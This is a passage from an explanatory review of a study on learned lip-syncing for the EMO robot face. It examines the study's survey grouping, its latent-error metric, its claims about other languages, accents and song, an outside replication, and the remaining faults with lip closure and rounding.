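Hu and colleagues argue that their method has the biggest advantage when speech needs precise lip shapes. People chose EMO's method 67.6% of the time for five clips "rich in closures and rounding", and 57.4% of the time for five clips the researchers describe as having fricatives (hissing or buzzing sounds such as /s/ and /v/) and open vowels. The researchers attribute the 10-point difference to lip closures and rounding being easier to see.

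The supplement's own descriptions of the clips do not support this grouping:

| Clip | Main sounds listed | Chose EMO's method | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bilabials, labiodentals, rounded vowels | 61% | Fricatives and open vowels |
| 5 | Bilabials, labiodentals, rounded vowels | 66% | Closures and rounding |
| 10 | Bilabials, labiodentals, fricatives | 60% | Fricatives and open vowels |
| 13 | Bilabials, labiodentals, fricatives | 72% | Closures and rounding |
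| 3 | Rounded vowels, alveolar plosives, sibilants | 67% | Closures and rounding |

*Labiodentals are /f/ and /v/, alveolar plosives are /t/ and /d/, and sibilants are hissing sounds such as /s/.*

Clips 4 and 5 have identical descriptions but are in opposite groups. The same is true of clips 10 and 13. Clip 3 is in the group for closures, although it is the only one of the 13 whose description lists no bilabials. None of the descriptions mentions open vowels.

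The grouping follows the scores more closely than the sounds. The "closures and rounding" group consists of the five clips where EMO's method did best, and the other group consists of the five where it did worst. The three clips in between, at 62%, 62% and 63%, are in neither group. Sorting the clips by score and then looking for a phonetic explanation would produce this pattern, although the supplement does not describe how the team chose the groups.

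The survey gives no good evidence that EMO's advantage depends on the sounds being spoken. With 100 people judging each clip, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 4.8 points, and the actual figure was 5.2. Even if every clip had the same true score, the top five would typically beat the bottom five by about nine points.

Testing the idea would take a different survey. Before collecting any answers, the team could choose some clips with many /b/, /p/ and /m/ sounds and others with few, then have several hundred people judge each clip.

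### Why did a moving jaw beat matched lip outlines?

EMO's method came first of the three in both the survey and the latent-error test, but a different method came last in each. The landmark baseline's average latent error was roughly half the amplitude baseline's, so it should have looked better. But more people chose the amplitude baseline than the landmark baseline in 12 of the 13 clips, and the two tied in the other.

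One likely reason is jitter, which latent error does not directly penalize. The landmark baseline's mouth can jump between stored pictures, while the amplitude baseline's jaw moves in time with the voice. *FMReward* (2026), a study of human preferences in facial animation, reports that scores based on a single correct recording can't properly detect jitter or unnatural expressions.

Viewers may also tolerate exaggerated lip movements. Serrano and Musialski weakened or exaggerated the fast component of lip movements recorded from real speech. When they removed it, viewers preferred the original in 74% of trials. When they doubled it, viewers showed no clear preference for the original. *On the role of Lip Articulation in Visual Speech Perception* (2022) similarly reports that, in experiments with moving dots and realistic faces, people consistently preferred exaggerated lip movements to weakened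 ones.

A jaw that opens too wide might therefore have a high latent error and still look acceptable. This explanation is less certain than the one about jitter, because those experiments changed the movement of an animated mouth, while the amplitude baseline moves only a robot's jaw. Hu and colleagues also do not report whether the jaw's movements were larger than normal.

The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because people chose only their favourite method. The 812 who chose EMO's did not rank the other two. If at least 58% of them preferred the landmark baseline to the amplitude baseline, then so did most viewers overall. When Fu and colleagues later had people rate each method separately on another robot, the landmark baseline scored higher for lip-sync, at 2.05 out of 5 against 1.69 for the amplitude baseline.

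Latent error can therefore separate a close copy from a poor one, but its other rankings need to be confirmed by viewers' judgments. The paper's tests in other languages lack that confirmation, because the team measured latent error but did not survey viewers.

### Were these the first human judges?

To explain why they had no established test to follow, Hu and colleagues write, "nor has any past research on robot lip motion reported human studies". This is incorrect because two of the research teams they cite had already published such studies.

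The first team worked on robots that a person operates from a distance. *Evaluation of formant-based lip motion generation in tele-operated humanoid robots* (Ishi, Liu and colleagues, 2012), which Hu and colleagues cite, describes a method that sets the height and width of a robot's mouth from the operator's voice. In a companion paper from the same year, *Evaluation of a formant-based speech-driven lip motion generation*, the team reported that people rated the lip movements of Geminoid-F, a female android, as more natural when the robot stretched the corners of its lips as well as opening its mouth.

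People gave the highest ratings to an animated face that used the same method, which suggests that the movements became somewhat less natural on the physical robot.

The same team had published a smaller experiment a year earlier, in *Speech-driven lip motion generation for tele-operated humanoid robots* (Ishi, Liu and colleagues, 2011). In it, people found lip movements based on the operator's voice more natural than those based on video of the operator.

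Strathearn and Ma's survey of 50 people is the other example, but it is weaker because participants rated how human the robots' mouths looked and how human their voices sounded, not whether their lips were well synchronized. Strathearn and Ma measured lip-sync themselves by comparing each robot's lip positions with a human mouth and with the output of animation software. Their own robot, Euclid, scored 86.7%, the highest of the 11.

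Hu and colleagues could fairly have claimed that their survey was much larger than Strathearn and Ma's. *Body-conductive acoustic sensors in human-robot communication* (2012) reports that people understood an operator's speech better when they could see a Geminoid robot's lips moving with it. Hu and colleagues did not test this with EMO. A similar experiment, perhaps with background noise, could show whether EMO's lips help people understand what it is saying.

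## Does it work in other languages, in other accents and in song?

EMO's lips copied their target videos about as closely in ten other languages as in English. But nobody checked whether the targets showed the right mouth shapes for those languages, so the result doesn't establish that EMO lip-syncs them correctly. Hu and colleagues did not test accents, and their evidence for singing is a film of one song.

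### One sentence in each language

Hu and colleagues had the robot speak one sentence each in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese, Hebrew and Arabic. They used two English recordings, the main one in a female voice (English1) and a second in an older man's voice (English2). As with the longer English passages, they compared the robot's face with a target video and calculated the latent error for every frame.

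The mean error for each of the ten other languages fell within English1's error bars. Russian and Chinese varied slightly more than the rest. A supplementary film shows the robot speaking all 11 languages.

The team plotted these errors on a chart but did not list them in a table, and the description of Hu and colleagues' public data does not mention one either. The error bars show the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical frame's error is from the average. The three English passages, for which the paper does give figures, suggest how wide such bars are:

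| English passage | Mean error | Standard deviation | Top of the error bar | Top of the bar compared with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0140 | 0.0091 | 0.0231 | 65% higher |
| 2 | 0.0118 | 0.0059 | 0.0177 | 50% higher |
| 3 | 0.0136 | 0.0062 | 0.0198 | 46% higher |

If English1 was similar, a language could have a mean error about 50% higher than English's and still fall within the bars. A large failure would still have shown up, because delaying the English passages by a single frame raised the error to about 0.05, more than twice the height of any of these bars.

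The number of frames also makes the test look bigger than it was. The chart gives the sample size for each language as the number of video frames in its sentence, but neighbouring frames show almost the same mouth. A common approximation for the number of independent observations is:

Effective sample = n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

Here n is the number of frames and r is the correlation between errors in consecutive frames. With 300 frames and a correlation of 0.9, the effective sample size is about 16.

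Among the three English passages, the highest mean error was 19% above the lowest, even though the language and method were the same. Hu and colleagues suggest that Russian and Chinese varied more because their sounds are more intricate, but the particular words or the speed of the voice could also explain it. Testing 20 or 30 sentences in each language, and treating each sentence as one observation regardless of its length, would help to separate these explanations.

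### What "unseen" means here

The robot's own networks receive no sound in any language, so EMO did not learn how English sounds match lip movements and then apply this to French or Korean. The paper's abstract could give that impression because it describes the ten languages as "unseen during training".

Those networks could have struggled with another language if it needed mouth shapes, or changes between shapes, that EMO had rarely practised. The low errors suggest that this was not a serious problem in the sentences the team chose.

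The program that makes the target video has to match French sounds with French mouth shapes. The paper does not name the program used for this test, but the method it describes uses Wav2Lip, which was trained on English-language television.

This could go wrong with the French word "tu". To say its vowel, a speaker holds the tongue roughly as for "ee" but rounds the lips as for "oo". A program trained on English, which has no such vowel, might treat the sound as an "ee" and draw the lips spread wide. EMO can round its lips, but it would copy the spread ones, so a French viewer might see it say "ti" even though the latent error would be low.

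Hu and colleagues conclude that training mostly in one or a few languages can be enough for a system that has to speak many, which would make it "highly scalable for global applications". The test can't establish this, because EMO's random movements are not in any language and whether multilingual training is needed depends on the program that draws the targets.

### Why English might be enough

There is good reason to expect the method to work in other languages, because lips can make only a few clearly different shapes and languages share many of them. Su, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *A Bridge from Audio to Video* that closing the lips, opening the mouth and moving the jaw are common to many languages, even though their sets of phonemes differ. English also has a fairly large set, compared with the global average of only about 30 phonemes cited by Hu and colleagues.

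Many differences between languages are also hard to see. In Mandarin, "ma" can mean "mother", "hemp", "horse" or "scold", depending on the tone (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *DisentTalk*). Speakers change the tone in the throat, so a robot can use much the same lip movements for all four words. Mandarin's "zh", "ch" and "sh" differ from their nearest English equivalents mainly in the position of the tongue, and EMO has no tongue.

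Other researchers think language has a larger visible effect. In *Polyglot*, Nocentini, Seo and colleagues (2026) write that French and German have distinct styles of articulation that affect the lips and jaw, and that tonal languages involve subtle facial movements. Their animation program therefore uses a transcript of the speech as well as the sound.

### Do programs trained on English draw the right mouths?

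The most direct evidence on Wav2Lip comes from its developers, Prajwal and colleagues, who tested it with synthetic speech after using Google Translate to put the words into about five other languages. The rating of 3.98 out of 5 for those videos suggests that Wav2Lip does not fail badly outside English. However, the team did not break the score down by language or report whether the raters spoke the languages they were judging.

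*MEMO* (2024) describes a newer video generator that also learned mostly from English. Its developers show examples in several languages, including Chinese, and report that the lips match the speech. These are demonstrations, like EMO's film, and don't include a score for each language.

Direct comparisons are less encouraging. In *MultiTalk*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested animated 3D heads by giving their videos, with noisy sound, to a speech recognition program that also reads lips. Accurate lip movements should help the program recognize more words. The team compared SelfTalk, an earlier animation program trained only on English, with their own program, MultiTalk, which was trained on many languages.

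| Language | Words wrong with SelfTalk | Words wrong with MultiTalk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8% | 42.4% | 0.4 points |
| Italian | 56.5% | 50.5% | 6.0 points |
| French | 68.3% | 63.0% | 5.3 points |
| Greek | 80.3% | 74.2% | 6.1 points |

Both programs did worse outside English, perhaps partly because the recognition program did too, so the gap between the two programs is more informative. They were almost level in English, but SelfTalk was five or six points behind in the other three languages.

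This is still modest evidence. The test set had 60 clips in 12 languages, or about five per language. MultiTalk was trained on about 20 hours of material and SelfTalk on about half an hour, so language was not the only difference. When Kim and colleagues measured the distance between the animated lips and those reconstructed from real video, SelfTalk was no less accurate in French than in English.

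Su and colleagues asked 20 speakers of each of 15 languages to rank eight video generators on videos in their own language. SadTalker, one of the older generators, came third for lip-sync among German speakers but last among French and Korean speakers. A generator that ranks well in one language may therefore rank poorly in another.

The team blames training sets dominated by English, but its own results only partly support this. When it trained three existing generators further on videos in 12 languages, the synchronization score rose by about 3% for one and by less than 1% for the other two. Adding languages was evidently not enough by itself to make a large difference.

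### Would a better score have settled it?

The standard scores for how well lips match sound would have been hard to compare across languages. Liu and colleagues measured one of them, LSE-C, on which higher is better, and real footage of people talking scored 8.3 in English but 7.2 in Chinese. All the generators they tested also scored lower in Chinese.

A lower score for EMO in Chinese would not necessarily mean that its lip-sync was worse, because the scoring network may be less reliable for Chinese speech or the two collections may differ in other ways. To find out, the team would need to compare EMO's scores in each language with those of recordings of people speaking it.

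*SyncVoice* (2025) describes a related problem in a program that generates speech to fit a video. Using information about the speaker's lips, the program produced English speech that scored higher than the original recording on standard measures of how well speech matches video, but its Chinese speech still scored lower than the original. The program's developers suggest that its video-processing components may have learned too little about Chinese articulation because they were trained mainly on footage in other languages.

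The simplest check would be to ask people who speak the languages, but Hu and colleagues used only English clips in their survey of 1,300 people. Twenty speakers for each of the ten other languages, as in Su and colleagues' study, would have added only 200 people.

In the paper's language test, the robot spoke one sentence in each language and did not hold a conversation. Some news coverage makes the test sound more ambitious, such as Nautilus's report that the method "even allowed for realistic chats in multiple languages".

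### A different voice is not a different accent

The claim about accents is based on the older man's voice in English2. Hu and colleagues report that the robot performed about as well with this voice as with the female voice, and they infer that the system could suit places where a robot meets people with varied "speech patterns, accents, and tones". BGR's *A Humanoid Robot Learned Expressions From YouTube, And The Results Are Terrifying* presents this as already achieved, describing "several languages and accents with perfect lip movements", though it also mentions the robot's trouble with "B" and "W".

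A speaker's age and sex mostly affect the pitch and quality of the voice, which the lips don't need to show, but an accent can change the lip shapes. For example, most people in England round their lips for the vowel in "hot", while most Americans don't. If a robot spoke with an English accent but moved its lips like an American, its lip movements would be slightly wrong, however closely they matched their target.

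Another problem with the inference is that EMO moves its lips to the voice from its own loudspeaker, so the accent of the person talking to it does not affect its lip movements. That person's accent matters to the speech recognition software, which the study did not test.

The team could have tested accents by recording people from several regions saying the same sentences, playing the recordings through EMO, and comparing its lip movements with theirs.

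### One song from an album

In another supplementary film, EMO lip-syncs to an English song that Hu and colleagues generated with Suno, an AI music service. Columbia Engineering says the song comes from the robot's "AI-generated debut album", called "hello world_".

The album has about a dozen songs. Creative Machines Lab says they are about EMO's experiences as a new robot, such as working with humans and learning to smile. In the featured song, a "metalman" wants to feel emotions and be believed. The lab's web page credits the robot with composing and singing the song, but the system in the paper only moves a face to match a recording.

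Hu and colleagues write that their system can generalize to "even songs", but they report no latent error, synchronization score or viewer ratings for singing. The film shows that the system can turn a song into mouth movements through the same steps it uses for speech. Viewers have to judge how well those movements fit the words.

The paper also does not mention whether the team removed the instruments before making the target video. This could matter because Wav2Lip was trained on speech, and a drumbeat or guitar might affect the mouth it draws.

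### What song asks of a face

Many songs have fewer syllables per second than speech, which makes them easier to lip-sync in one way, but singers hold vowels for longer. At 30 frames a second, a two-second vowel fills 60 frames, and the mouth has to stay open and almost still throughout. A slight tremor that would go unnoticed in a short spoken vowel could become obvious.

Singers also tend to open their mouths wider, especially on loud or high notes. When EMO does the same, its skin pulls harder on the mechanism, and its jaw has further to travel before the next closed-lip sound. EMO's later rounds of practice concentrated on mouth shapes used in speech, so it may have had less practice with very wide ones.

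EMO differs most from a human singer in expressing emotion. A singer's eyes, brows and cheeks usually help convey the feeling of a song, but EMO's method deals mainly with the mouth. The FAT, the network that controls EMO's movements, was trained on motor commands for the lips, jaw and corners of the mouth. The paper describes no way to make the robot's brows respond to a sad line.

### A robot built to sing

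Xu and colleagues tackled these problems with SingingBot, a system they tested on a different robot, called Hobbs, in January 2026.

SingingBot starts with a voice recording, a portrait and a short written description of the performance. Hallo3, a video generator trained on a large collection of videos of people, animates the portrait so that it appears to sing. Another program then describes each frame with 52 numbers, each measuring one facial movement, such as how far the jaw has opened.

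The last step uses motor settings that animators made by hand for one or more strengths of each important expression. Software fills in the positions between them. For example, if the jaw motor were set to 0.2 for a half-open mouth and 0.6 for a fully open one, a mouth three-quarters open would get 0.4. The software adds up the adjustments for all the facial movements to get the final motor positions.

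The team tested the system on 40 sung clips of three to four seconds in several languages, including Chinese and Japanese. In a separate survey, 40 people rated clips of about seven seconds on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Method | LSE-D (lower is better) | LSE-C (higher is better) | Viewers' lip-sync rating | Viewers' realism rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingingBot | 11.10 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 3.02 |
| Learned network | 12.43 | 1.50 | 2.21 | 1.94 |
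| Nearest stored expression | 12.83 | 1.48 | 1.87 | 1.50 |
| Random commands | 14.89 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 1.21 |

The four methods rank in the same order in the viewers' ratings and on both synchronization scores, which makes SingingBot's lead more convincing. Its realism rating of 3.02 is almost exactly in the middle of the scale, so viewers found the performance neither very lifelike nor very unnatural, though they rated its lip-sync higher.

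The synchronization scores are less favorable. Prajwal and colleagues measured an average LSE-D of 12.6 for dubbed clips, in which the lips and the voice belong to different languages, and about 7 for properly synchronized videos. SingingBot's LSE-D of 11.1 is closer to that of the dubbed clips. Its LSE-C is no better than the 2.0 to 2.6 they found when they paired videos with unrelated or translated speech. The comparison is rough because those clips show people talking, not a robot singing.

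To measure emotion, Xu and colleagues used a program that rates how pleasant and how excited a face looks in each frame. They plotted the ratings as points on a square, discarded the most extreme 5%, and measured the area the rest covered. SingingBot covered about nine times as much as the next-best method, but only about 1% of the square. A larger area does not show that the emotions suited the songs. The viewers' ratings for emotional resonance are better evidence of that. SingingBot scored 3.05, and no other method scored above 1.73.

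Much of SingingBot's advantage came from the video it copied. When the team replaced Hallo3's singing portraits with simpler computer animation, the LSE-D rose to 14.4, almost as bad as the score for random commands. EMO also copies a generated video, so its singing probably depends heavily on how well a program trained on television speech draws a singing mouth.

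## What did other teams find when they tried this method or another?

The best outside test of EMO's method came in November 2026, when Fu and colleagues rebuilt it on a different robot. The method again beat the simple alternatives by a wide margin, but came second to ROSE, the team's own system. Other groups have kept using hand-built rules or worked on the rest of the face.

### The Columbia method on another robot

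Fu's team shared no members with the Columbia team. Its robot has 34 actuators and moves its lips with cables, whereas EMO uses rigid linkages. The team retrained the Columbia method on 129,431 recorded frames of its robot making random movements, compared with 20,000 frames for EMO.

The team also rebuilt three of the Columbia baselines, then ran every method on the same face with three clips from RAVDESS, a public collection of acted speech and song.

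| Method | "Kids are talking by the door" (spoken) | "Dogs are sitting by the door" (spoken) | "Kids are talking by the door" (sung) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE | 0.0158 | 0.0147 | 0.0171 |
| Columbia method | 0.0202 | 0.0169 | 0.0195 |
| Landmark baseline | 0.4520 | 0.4034 | 0.4318 |
| Random selection | 0.5985 | 0.5969 | 0.6180 |
| Amplitude baseline | 0.6855 | 0.8295 | 0.9016 |

*Mean latent error; lower is better.*

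The landmark baseline's error was 22 to 24 times the Columbia method's, and the baselines ranked in the same order as in the original study. So the method works without EMO's specific mechanism and without the method's inventors running it.

Hu and colleagues showed EMO singing but did not report an error for it. In the rerun, the method's error on a sung clip fell between its errors on the two spoken sentences. That is encouraging, although the clip lasts only 4.4 seconds.

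Viewers also rated anonymized videos of the robot on three five-point scales:

| Method | Realism | Emotional resonance | Lip-sync |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE | 3.41 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Columbia method | 2.98 | 2.73 | 3.40 |
| Landmark baseline | 1.72 | 1.66 | 2.05 |
| Amplitude baseline | 1.52 | 1.47 | 1.69 |
| Random selection | 1.34 | 1.41 | 1.38 |

Participants in the original survey only picked the best of three videos, so these ratings are better evidence of how good the method looks. Its lip-sync scored above the middle of the scale and its realism almost exactly in the middle. But the realism score partly reflects how Fu's robot looks, so EMO might have scored higher or lower.

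These viewers preferred the landmark baseline to the amplitude baseline on all three scales, the reverse of the Columbia result. Having six times as many stored frames may have helped the landmark method, which could then find closer matches and make smaller jumps between them.

### How far to trust the comparison

ROSE's lead over the Columbia method is much less certain than the Columbia method's lead over the baselines. ROSE's mean latent error was 12% to 22% lower than the Columbia method's, but the three clips come from one actor and last 12 seconds in total. Each clip contains only one sound that closes the lips, the /b/ in "by", and none contains an /f/, a /v/ or a /w/.

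ROSE may also have had an advantage with this test material. Every actor in RAVDESS performs the same two sentences, and the part of ROSE that turns sound into movement was trained partly on RAVDESS. The team kept the test actor out of the training set, but the set still included other people saying the same words. If the rerun used Wav2Lip to draw its target videos, as the Columbia paper describes, the Columbia method had not been trained on these sentences.

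Fu and colleagues do not report how many people rated the videos or how much their ratings varied. If each method's ratings had a standard deviation of one point, then with ten independent ratings per method, the standard error of the difference between two averages would be about 0.45, which is larger than ROSE's lead of 0.38 for lip-sync. With 100 ratings per method, the standard error would be about 0.14, and the lead would be fairly convincing. The Columbia method's lead of 1.35 over the landmark baseline would be hard to dismiss even with ten ratings per method.

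The team was also comparing its own method with a rival's, and it presumably knew better how to tune its own. The paper does not specify which encoder produced the latent vectors used for scoring. If it was ROSE's, the measure may have favoured ROSE, just as Columbia's measure may have favoured its own method.

The errors also cannot show whether the Columbia method worked better on EMO or on Fu's robot, because each encoder has its own scale and Fu's team scored only the mouth region. If one encoder's numbers were all twice as large as another's, the same lip movements would produce four times the mean squared error.

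When the clips are matched in the order each paper lists them, the Columbia method's errors in the rerun are 1.43 to 1.44 times those in the original paper, and the amplitude baseline's are all about 1.09 times the original ones. This consistency is surprising because the robots, sentences and training data were different. With only three clips it could be a coincidence, and Fu and colleagues do not discuss it. Until another team repeats the test, the ranking of the methods deserves more confidence than the exact error values.

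### From sound to movement without a video

The Columbia method generates a video of the robot speaking, then computes the motor commands that would reproduce it. ROSE skips the video step and uses three networks.

The first network learns to describe facial movement separately from the face that makes it:

z = w_id + U × w_mot

Here z is the full description of a picture, w_id describes whose face it is, and w_mot describes what the face is doing. U is a set of basic movements shared by all faces. Two faces making the same expression should have similar values of w_mot even if one is human and the other is silicone, so ROSE can learn about movement from videos of people. EMO's encoder learned only from pictures of EMO.

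The second network produces w_mot from sound. It begins with random numbers for every frame and changes them in small steps:

new value = old value + step size × v

The network estimates v, the direction and speed of the change. In training, the software takes random numbers, x₀, and a real movement, x₁, and penalizes the network when v differs from x₁ − x₀. If a number starts at −0.4 and should end at 0.6, the correct v is 1, and four steps of 0.25 take the number through −0.15, 0.10 and 0.35 to 0.60.

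For each frame, this network uses only the sound just before and after that moment, which helps match the lips to the right syllable. Without this feature, the lip-sync error (LSE-D) of ROSE's animated faces increased from 6.44 to 7.18. The size of that effect is uncertain, because the paper also reports a score of 9.79 for the complete system on what appears to be the same set of clips.

The third network turns w_mot into motor commands. It learned to do this from the robot's random movements, and it limits how far and how fast each motor can go.

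Fu and colleagues report that this direct route raised the robot's rate from 15 to 60 frames a second, so a lip closure lasting a tenth of a second gets six commands instead of one or two. However, they do not identify the slower system as the Columbia method, and one of the steps they say they removed, finding landmarks, is not part of that method.

Zhang and colleagues also found that methods that drew a face and located its landmarks ran at about six frames a second on their robot's onboard computer, which is too slow for conversation. A network that converted standard facial-movement values straight into motor commands ran at about 2,400 frames a second, leaving plenty of time for other work. That figure excludes the time needed to produce the movement values from speech, and the motors accept only 30 commands a second.

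Speed matters less for a scripted speech or a song, because the computer can prepare every command beforehand. Drawing a video first also meant that the Columbia team did not have to collect footage of people, because Wav2Lip had already learned from it. ROSE's sound-and-text network, by comparison, needed 24,021 training clips. A team could also replace Wav2Lip with a better program without rebuilding the whole system.

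The rerun can't show how much of ROSE's lead came from skipping the video, because the two systems also differ in their training data and in how they generate movement.

### Rules built from recorded movements

In *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling* (April 2026), Li, Huang and Li instead updated the older rule-based method for Mandarin and used it on a head with 14 degrees of freedom in the mouth.

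Older systems usually store each viseme as a still shape, but Li's team stored 14 visemes as short movements. People repeated a sound in front of an iPhone, whose depth camera tracked their faces 60 times a second. Software split the recording into repetitions, averaged them and kept 27 measurements related to the lips and jaw.

To speak, the system recognizes the words in a recording, splits each syllable into its sounds and looks up the matching visemes. It then blends them to imitate coarticulation, the way neighbouring sounds affect each other's mouth shapes. For a syllable with two visemes, the formula is:

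V(τ) = (1 − w) × V₁(τ) + w × V₂(τ)

w = [(1 − cos πτ) / 2]^0.7

V₁ is the consonant's movement and V₂ the vowel's. Progress through the syllable, τ, runs from 0 to 1, and w is the weight given to the vowel. As a simplified example, suppose that in "ba" the jaw is closed for the /b/ and has an opening of 0.8 for the vowel:

| Progress through "ba" | Weight of the vowel | Jaw opening |
|---|---|---|
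| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.80 |

The cosine makes the change gradual at both ends, and the exponent controls when the vowel takes over. Li, Huang and Li's exponent of 0.7 gives the vowel half the weight after 42% of the syllable, compared with 50% for an exponent of 1. They write that 0.7 makes the consonant last longer, giving the motors time to close the lips, but that effect would require an exponent above 1. Even with 0.7, the mouth holds the consonant for longer than the voice does. A Mandarin consonant usually takes up less than a fifth of its syllable, and a fifth of the way through, the formula still gives it 81% of the weight.

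For syllables with three visemes, such as "zuo", the system blends the first into the second and then the second into the third. A table of weights converts the 27 measurements into motor positions. The team calculated a first version of the table from recordings of people, then corrected it by hand while watching the robot.

They tested four versions on four five-syllable sentences and compared the results with the tracked faces of people reading the same sentences:

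| Version | Correlation with human jaw movement (higher is better) | Jaw error (lower is better) | Jerk (lower is smoother) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still visemes | 0.155 | 0.315 | 11.63 |
| Moving visemes, no blending | 0.443 | 0.305 | 20.84 |
| Moving visemes, blended | 0.489 | 0.280 | 11.77 |
| Blended, with loudness and smoothing added | 0.595 | 0.177 | 1.01 |

Jerk measures how suddenly acceleration changes. People scored 1.78, so the final version moved more smoothly than a human face. The team attributes the difference to small muscle tremors and tracking noise in the human recordings. But smoothing can blur quick movements, and the paper includes no measurement of whether the lips still close fully.

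Blending made the movement much less jerky but raised the correlation only from 0.443 to 0.489. Using moving visemes, and later adding loudness and smoothing, helped more. The accuracy scores also favor a system that uses loudness, because they cover only jaw opening, which tends to follow the loudness of the voice. A mouth could score well without rounding its lips for "oo". The team did not ask viewers for their opinion or compare the system with a learned one.

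Li and colleagues argue for rules mainly because rules give engineers more control. If the robot bites its lip too weakly on an /f/, an engineer can adjust that viseme or the weight of one motor, whereas a neural network has no entry for /f/ to correct. They also argue that rules can run on a robot's own small computer, while large video generators often need outside hardware. This is plausible because the blending takes only simple arithmetic, but the paper reports no running times.

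Their system also avoids one of the problems Hu and colleagues see in rules, because a single formula blends every pair of visemes and nobody has to write a separate rule for each combination. But the system still needs software to recognize the words and their timing, it would need new visemes for many other languages, and engineers have to tune it by hand.

### When only the mouth moves

A robot with perfect lip movements might still look unnatural if the rest of its face stays still. A group led from Tsinghua University in Beijing has tested this in two studies.

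*Morpheus*, published in July 2025, describes a face with 33 actuators, including two for the tongue. The team had it speak 100 sentences with happy, angry, disgusted and fearful expressions, and used a computer program to identify the emotion in each video. The program was right 80% of the time with the whole face moving, 43% with only the mouth and 45% with only the eyebrows. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. With only the mouth moving, the program was most accurate for happiness, at 65%, and least accurate for disgust, at 31%.

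The team also surveyed 50 people, who chose Morpheus' expressions as the most realistic in 84% of comparisons with three other robot faces, including Eva and the 2024 version of EMO. Those comparisons didn't test lip-sync because they used still images, and the images of the other robots came from published papers and demonstrations. In a separate test, participants compared 20 clips of Morpheus speaking with recordings of people and gave the robot an average of 7.6 out of 10.

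In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues, from the same group, ran a more direct test. They had robots perform four film dialogues and switched off different parts of the performance. After watching the original scene, 100 people rated each version out of 10:

| Version | Range of average ratings across the four scenes |
|---|---|
| Full system | 7.9–8.3 |
| Listener keeps a neutral face | 6.4–7.2 |
| Random neck movement | 6.2–6.8 |
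| No neck movement | 6.1–6.6 |
| Speaker moves only the mouth | 5.5–6.1 |

The mouth-only version scored lowest throughout, about two points below the full system. This is better evidence than a comparison between different teams' robots because the versions used the same robots and dialogue. Random neck movement scored barely higher than no neck movement, so extra motion alone doesn't explain the full system's higher scores.

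The result doesn't show that lips are unimportant, because the study had no version with bad lip-sync for comparison. On the study's scale, 5 to 6 meant "acceptable". Participants rated the whole performance, including how well the robots responded to each other, so a silent listener with a frozen face would naturally lose points. Of the 100 participants, 95 reported a background in robotics, computer vision, film or interaction design, so they may have noticed details that other people would miss.

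Fu's ratings suggest the same. ROSE beat the Columbia method by 0.63 points on emotional resonance, its largest lead, and by 0.38 on lip-sync. ROSE generates movement for the whole face, while Hu and colleagues designed their method for the lips and jaw. A useful next test would give both systems the same eye, brow and neck movements so that viewers could compare the lips alone.

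## What does the robot still get wrong?

In Columbia Engineering's press release, Lipson says the team had "particular difficulties" with hard sounds such as "B" and sounds that need puckered lips, such as "W". The paper mentions neither problem. Hu and colleagues write that the robot "accurately forms the necessary closed-lip shape" for the /b/ in "blue" and the /m/ in "grandma". They also praise its smooth movement through "between", the only word on their list with a /w/.

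Both accounts can be true. EMO might close its lips well when it says "blue" alone, starting from rest, and still fail in a sentence, where the lips often have to close after an open vowel. Lipson may also have been thinking partly of earlier versions of the robot. But he adds that these abilities "will likely improve", which suggests the problem remained.

He names "B" but not "M" or "P", which is odd because the three look the same on the lips. Speed may explain this, since a speaker can draw out an /m/, but a /b/ usually closes the lips for only about a tenth of a second, or three frames of video.

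The three test passages contain too few /b/ and /w/ sounds to show whether the robot forms them correctly, with only seven /b/ sounds and five /w/ sounds in 49 seconds. If the lips stayed open for three frames on every /b/, that would affect 21 of the 1,473 frames, or 1.4%, and might barely change the average error. Four of the five /w/ sounds are in the second passage ("within", "require", "awareness" and "which"), yet that passage had the lowest average error.

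The fault could also come from Wav2Lip drawing the lips slightly apart, the motor network commanding too little movement, or the face failing to carry out the command in time. To find the cause, the team could check whether the lips touch in the target video, then have the robot hold its closing command for a second. If the extra time let the lips seal, the problem would be speed.

### Why soft lips are hard to seal and pucker

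Muscle runs all the way around a person's lips. When it tightens, it can press the lips together along their whole length or draw them into a small ring. EMO has no equivalent. Its linkages hold the skin at four places, one on each lip and one at each corner of the mouth, and the silicone in between moves only when the skin next to it moves.

For a /b/, the lips have to meet along their whole width. A slight bulge or sag can leave a gap near one corner even when the middle is shut. Pushing the lips together harder might close the gap, but it could also squash the middle out of shape.

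When the robot puckers its lips, it has too much skin. Suppose its mouth is 60 millimetres wide at rest and the corners move in until they are 40 millimetres apart. Muscle shortens when it contracts, but silicone mostly keeps its length, so the extra 20 millimetres has to bend forward, fold or bunch up. Only an even forward bend looks like a pout. The skin has some time to settle into that shape for the "oo" in "blue", but for the /w/ in "we", the lips must round and then spread again almost at once.

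Changing the skin might not solve both problems. A stiffer lip would probably keep a straighter edge for a /b/ but resist the bend that a /w/ needs. 周, writing about the faces that Hu's company AheadForm now makes, explains that motors can't pull a skin that is too stiff, while one that is too soft deforms, tears or eventually sags. Small errors in a motor's force or position can also turn a smile into a twitch.

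### Lips that start too late

Hu and colleagues report a timing fault. People typically begin shaping their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before they make a sound, so that the mouth is ready when the sound starts. For example, they silently round their lips before saying "we".

EMO's motor network can't look that far ahead. It receives the latent vectors for the current frame and the next one, and at about 30 frames a second the next frame is only 33 milliseconds away. One passage of the paper calls both vectors "future" ones, which could mean that the second is two frames ahead, but even that would be too short:

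| | Time ahead | Frames ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Next frame | 33 ms | 1 |
| Two frames ahead | 67 ms | 2 |
| Shortest typical human lead | 80 ms | 2.4 |
| Longest typical human lead | 300 ms | 9 |

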